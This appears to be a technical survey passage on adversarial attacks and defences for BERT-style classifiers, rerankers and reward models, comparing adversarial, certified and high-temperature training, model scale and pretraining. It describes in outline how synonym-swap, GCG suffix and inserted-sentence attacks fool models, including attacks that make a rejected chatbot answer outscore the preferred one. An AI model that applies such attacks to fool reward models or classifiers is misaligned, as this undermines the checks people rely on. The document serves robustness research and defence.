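Online training lowers the attack success rate from roughly 56% to 16% without lowering clean accuracy. The edits seem mostly valid, since readers correctly labelled 98% of a small sample of original reviews and 96% of the attacked versions. So most of BERT's weakness to these edits isn't an unavoidable result of its architecture.

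However, the training data also changed. The model can learn from the edited reviews which swaps do not change the label, and 25,000 ordinary reviews may contain little information about that. The attacks in the table also use the same synonym list as the training did.

### Defences that only confuse the attacker

Wang and Lin compared many defences on the same models in their 2025 benchmark. These are their results for BERT on SST-2. The training times are for RoBERTa on the same data.

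| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 6.6% | 28.1% | 1× |
| PGD | 92.6% | 8.7% | 34.3% | 6.3× |
| FreeLB | 92.0% | 8.6% | 31.8% | 2.6× |
| TAVAT | 92.6% | 10.7% | 34.3% | 4.2× |
| Flooding-X | 89.8% | 11.6% | 30.4% | 1.2× |
| Label smoothing | 91.8% | 12.3% | 39.2% | 1.1× |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.2% | 15.5% | 39.4% | 1.2× |
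| High temperature (TTSO) | 91.7% | 41.6% | 50.9% | 1.1× |
| Varying temperature (TTSO++) | 91.8% | 43.3% | 53.3% | 1.1× |

PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, which shift embeddings, barely help against TextFooler. Flooding-X stops the training error from falling below a set level, and label smoothing trains the model towards slightly less than full confidence. The two temperature methods produce by far the largest gains and need no adversarial texts. If these gains are real, a tiny change to the training objective removes much of the vulnerability.

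To turn scores into probabilities, a network normally computes

p_c = exp(l_c / T) / Σ_k exp(l_k / T),

where l_c is the raw score of class c and the temperature T is 1. TTSO trains with T = 10, which brings the probabilities closer together, so the network learns to push its raw scores further apart. TTSO++ (Wang and Lin's own variant) adds up to about 0.5 to the temperature on two-class data, depending on how uncertain the model is. It is hard to see why such a small adjustment would matter much.

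The method comes from *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which also explains why such gains can be deceptive. TextFooler chooses its edits using the model's probabilities. Suppose a review's correct class leads by 5 in raw score, and an edit cuts the lead to 4. The probability falls from 0.993 to 0.982, which shows the attacker that the edit helped. If all raw scores are ten times larger, the lead falls from 50 to 40, and the computer rounds both probabilities to exactly 1. The attacker then detects no change, although the edit has brought the model just as close to an error.

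Raina and colleagues demonstrated this on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained on short film reviews. They lowered the temperature of the finished model, which makes its probabilities more extreme without changing its predicted labels. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. They then attacked a rescaled copy with less extreme probabilities and gave the resulting texts to the overconfident model, whose accuracy fell back to 17.8%. When they made the same correction for a published adversarial training method, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 18.4%.

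High-temperature training still improves accuracy under this test, but by much less. With T = 200 and the correction, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.8% to 26.8%. On the same film reviews, Wang and Lin report a rise from 9.9% to 47.8% for DeBERTa with T = 10. They used the attack's default settings and describe no correction, so much of that gain may be an illusion.

Ivgi and Berant's results are less open to this objection. One of their attacks tries random permitted edits, and whether any of them flips the label doesn't depend on the model's apparent confidence. Online training still raised BERT's accuracy under this attack from 73.1% to 87.0%.

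### Robust to which edits?

Robustness gained by training against one search method carries over fairly well to other searches for the same kind of edit. In Ivgi and Berant's test, accuracy under a genetic algorithm not used in training rose from 54.1% to 81.9%. Robustness carries over less well to a different kind of edit. When Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on misspellings made by DeepWordBug, accuracy rose from 20.1% to 37.4% under that attack, but only from 17.8% to 22.4% under TextFooler.

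*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested this more systematically on models that score texts instead of labelling them. A retriever finds passages for a search query, a reranker sorts them by relevance, and a reward model rates a chatbot's answers. An attack succeeds if an edited irrelevant passage ranks first, or if an edited rejected answer scores higher than the preferred one.

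For most attacks, they added a penalty to the training objective whenever an edited text x′ scored higher than the original x:

[max(0, s(x′) − s(x))]².

The table shows results for a reranker built on Qwen3-0.6B and a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B. The first attack uses gradients to swap tokens. The number in brackets is the average number of steps it needed, counting each failure as 512 steps. The second attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeds if the score goes up at all.

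| Training | Reranker, token swaps | Reranker, inserted sentence | Reward model, token swaps | Reward model, inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% (62) | 21.1% | 95.3% (94) | 2.3% |
| Against token swaps | 88.3% (178) | 21.8% | 68.3% (258) | 2.0% |
| Against inserted text | 100% (52) | 0.2% | 92.0% (142) | 0.03% |
| Several methods combined | 94.5% (151) | 0.3% | 64.7% (272) | 0.03% |

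Training the reranker against token swaps nearly tripled the attacker's work but didn't help against inserted sentences. Training it against inserted text almost eliminated that weakness but made token-swap attacks slightly easier. Protection carried over more in the reward model, at least from inserted text to token swaps. Combining the training methods protected both models against both attacks without making the reranker worse at ranking.

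The success rates for token swaps are high because the attack is so permissive. It tests 256 candidates at each step and can run for up to 512 steps, enough to rewrite a whole passage. These rates therefore aren't comparable with those of synonym attacks on classifiers.

Training cut the attack's success rate from 21.1% to 0.2% without changing the architecture, so the architecture was not what made the reranker react to an inserted sentence. But each kind of training fixes mainly the weakness it targets, so success against one attack doesn't show that training could remove every weakness.

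### Training with a guarantee

A failed attack can't show that a classifier is safe, since a better search for harmful edits might have succeeded. Certified training avoids this search by calculating a limit on how much damage any permitted edit could do.

Jia and colleagues use a method called interval bound propagation:

1. For each word, they take the embeddings of all its permitted replacements and note the lowest and highest value in each dimension. If "superb", "terrific" and "magnificent" have first values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, the interval is 0.6 to 0.9.
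2. They pass these intervals through the network. For a layer that computes Σ_j a_j x_j + b, the highest possible output uses the top of the interval wherever a_j is positive and the bottom wherever it is negative. The lowest possible output does the reverse.
3. They repeat this for every layer, up to the class scores and the error.

If the correct class still wins in the worst case, no combination of swaps can flip the label, however many words the attacker changes. Training then minimises

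(1 − κ) · (ordinary error) + κ · (upper bound on the error),

where κ sets how much weight the guarantee gets.

The intervals also allow combinations of values that no real word has, so a classifier may be robust on a text even when the method can't prove it. Its true robustness lies between the certified accuracy and its accuracy under an actual attack. These are the results on IMDB, with a genetic algorithm as the attack:

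| Architecture | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word embeddings | Ordinary | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| LSTM | Ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Averaged word embeddings | Random edits added | 34.6% | 3.5% |
| Convolutional | Random edits added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| LSTM | Random edits added | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Averaged word embeddings | Certified | 70.5% | 68.9% |
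| Convolutional | Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM | Certified | 64.7% | 63.0% |

This experiment varies architecture and training separately, with the task, the reviews and the attack held fixed. Changing from ordinary to certified training raises accuracy under attack by 58 to 67 points. Changing the architecture makes a difference of less than 3 points after ordinary training and about 10 after certified training. Even those 10 points may partly come from the method, because the intervals tend to widen over the many steps of an LSTM. (All three models are neural networks. The simplest one averages the embeddings and passes the result through two layers.)

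This training lowers accuracy on unedited text, from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network. On SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, the simplest model fell from 83% to 79%. The certified convolutional network was only 86% accurate even on its own training reviews, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter intervals might recover some of the loss, so it needn't be permanent. Even allowing for the lower accuracy on unedited text, the attack success rate fell from about 91% to about 7%.

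The guarantee covers only the permitted swaps, here up to eight near neighbours per word, filtered by a language model. It doesn't cover typos, added words or unlisted synonyms. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies the same approach to character swaps as well and reports clean accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training.

A robust classifier has to tolerate small changes of meaning without ignoring large ones. Giving all neighbouring words the same embedding seems to be an easier way to get a guarantee, but it would erase large differences too. Jia and colleagues found that it would put 19,122 of 50,000 words in a single group that contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Each word is close in meaning to the next, but the chains of neighbours are long enough to connect opposites.

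Architecture does limit what anyone can prove about a model's robustness. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found interval bounds useless for BERT because they grow exponentially with the number of layers. A method called SAFER avoids this problem by taking a vote over randomly edited copies of a text, without looking inside the model. In the same paper's tests, SAFER gained some robustness only when its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82%. But a model without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, and the difficulty of certifying BERT doesn't explain why attacks on it succeed.

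### Larger models of the same design

Training a larger version of the same design might help by itself. The Pythia models are well suited to testing this because they range from 14 million to 12 billion weights and were all trained on the same text in the same way. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, Howe, Zajac and colleagues fine-tuned these models to detect spam and to classify IMDB reviews. They then attacked the fine-tuned models with GCG, which adds ten tokens to the end of the input and improves them one at a time, using gradients to find promising replacements.

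Larger models were generally harder to fool, but not consistently. The later version, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), reports that the attack fooled the smallest model on nearly every IMDB review and the largest on less than 20%. But on spam, the attack succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. In a task that asks which of two words is longer, size made no difference. Results for Qwen2.5, a newer family, were similarly mixed.

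Chance may explain some of the irregularity. In the earlier version, Howe and colleagues started fine-tuning from different points in the last tenth of pretraining and varied the random starting weights of the final layer. Together these changes affected robustness at least as much as a tenfold difference in model size did. Models with the same architecture and almost identical training histories can evidently differ a lot in how easy they are to fool.

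Adversarial training reduced vulnerability far more reliably. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more texts and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and clean ones. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, usually without reducing accuracy on clean texts. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation. For any given size, an attacker could still keep up while increasing computation more slowly than the defender.

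The protection depended on where the attacker put the extra tokens. The models had trained on tokens at the end of the text. When the tokens came 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. So the models may have learned to ignore odd text near the end rather than irrelevant text in general.

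It is less clear whether size helps robustness carry over from weak attacks to strong ones. In the earlier version, training on random tokens protected models with more than 100 million weights well against GCG but gave smaller models little protection. In the later version, the smaller models benefited more.

### Pretraining

Pretraining is another way to vary the data a network learns from while keeping its architecture fixed. Ideally, we would fine-tune the same network with and without pretraining and attack both. The earlier comparison by Hsieh and colleagues came close. The success rate of a synonym attack was 9 points lower against BERT with pretraining than without it, though some of that difference may reflect model size.

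Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, approached the question from the other side. They noticed that adversarial training moves BERT's weights steadily away from their pretrained values, and suspected that the model was forgetting useful things about English. Their method adds a term to the training objective that rewards the fine-tuned model for keeping information from the pretrained one. Formally, it maximises

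I(S; Y) + I(S; T | Y),

where S is the fine-tuned model's internal representation of a text, T is the pretrained model's, Y is the label and I measures shared information. The first part rewards predicting the label. The second rewards retaining whatever else the pretrained model knew about texts with that label.

| Training on IMDB | BERT, genetic attack | BERT, PWWS | RoBERTa, genetic attack | RoBERTa, PWWS |
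|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.1% | 40.7% | 42.1% | 45.6% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 74.8% | 68.3% | 70.3% | 63.3% |
| The same, retaining pretrained features | 77.2% | 70.1% | 73.5% | 66.3% |

(The figures are accuracies under attack.)

Retaining the pretrained features adds 2 to 3 points, while adversarial training adds 18 to 37. The pretrained features therefore seem useful for robustness, but ordinary fine-tuning makes little use of them.

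Jia and colleagues also ran a genetic attack on IMDB, but comparing their figures with these is only suggestive, because the two teams may have used different rules for the edits. After ordinary training, BERT kept 38.1% accuracy under attack and the convolutional network kept 7.9%. After robust training, they kept 74.8% and 75.0%. If the attacks were equally strong, BERT's advantage over a much simpler network disappeared once both were trained for robustness.

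### Changing the architecture instead

Some defences alter the network itself. The bottleneck layer described earlier raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by about 34 points. In Wang and Lin's benchmark, changing only the training raised BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews by about the same amount at best, from 3.9% to 38.1%. The two tests weren't designed to match, and it isn't clear how much of either gain would remain after correcting for extreme confidence. The bottleneck also has its own training objective, and the growth bound matrix defence works through a penalty during training, so neither is a purely architectural change.

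Jia and colleagues' SNLI experiments allow a matched comparison of models with and without attention. One model only adds up word embeddings within each sentence, and the other also uses attention to compare words between the two sentences.

| Training | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.5% | 40.3% |
| Random edits added | 68.5% | 70.8% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 73.7% |

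Adding attention changes accuracy under attack by at most 2.3 points, while certified training raises it by more than 33 points. The attention was between two sentences in a small model, so the result might not apply to a transformer's many attention layers.

A small architectural change can make a large difference when combined with the right training. Jia and colleagues' models first pass each pretrained word embedding through an extra learned layer. During certified training, this layer can rearrange the embeddings so that the intervals fit tightly around each group of synonyms. Without the layer, they couldn't get the convolutional network's certified accuracy on IMDB above 52.2% on their development reviews, compared with 74.2% on the test reviews with it. They also couldn't exceed 52.2% when they kept the layer but calculated the intervals before it.
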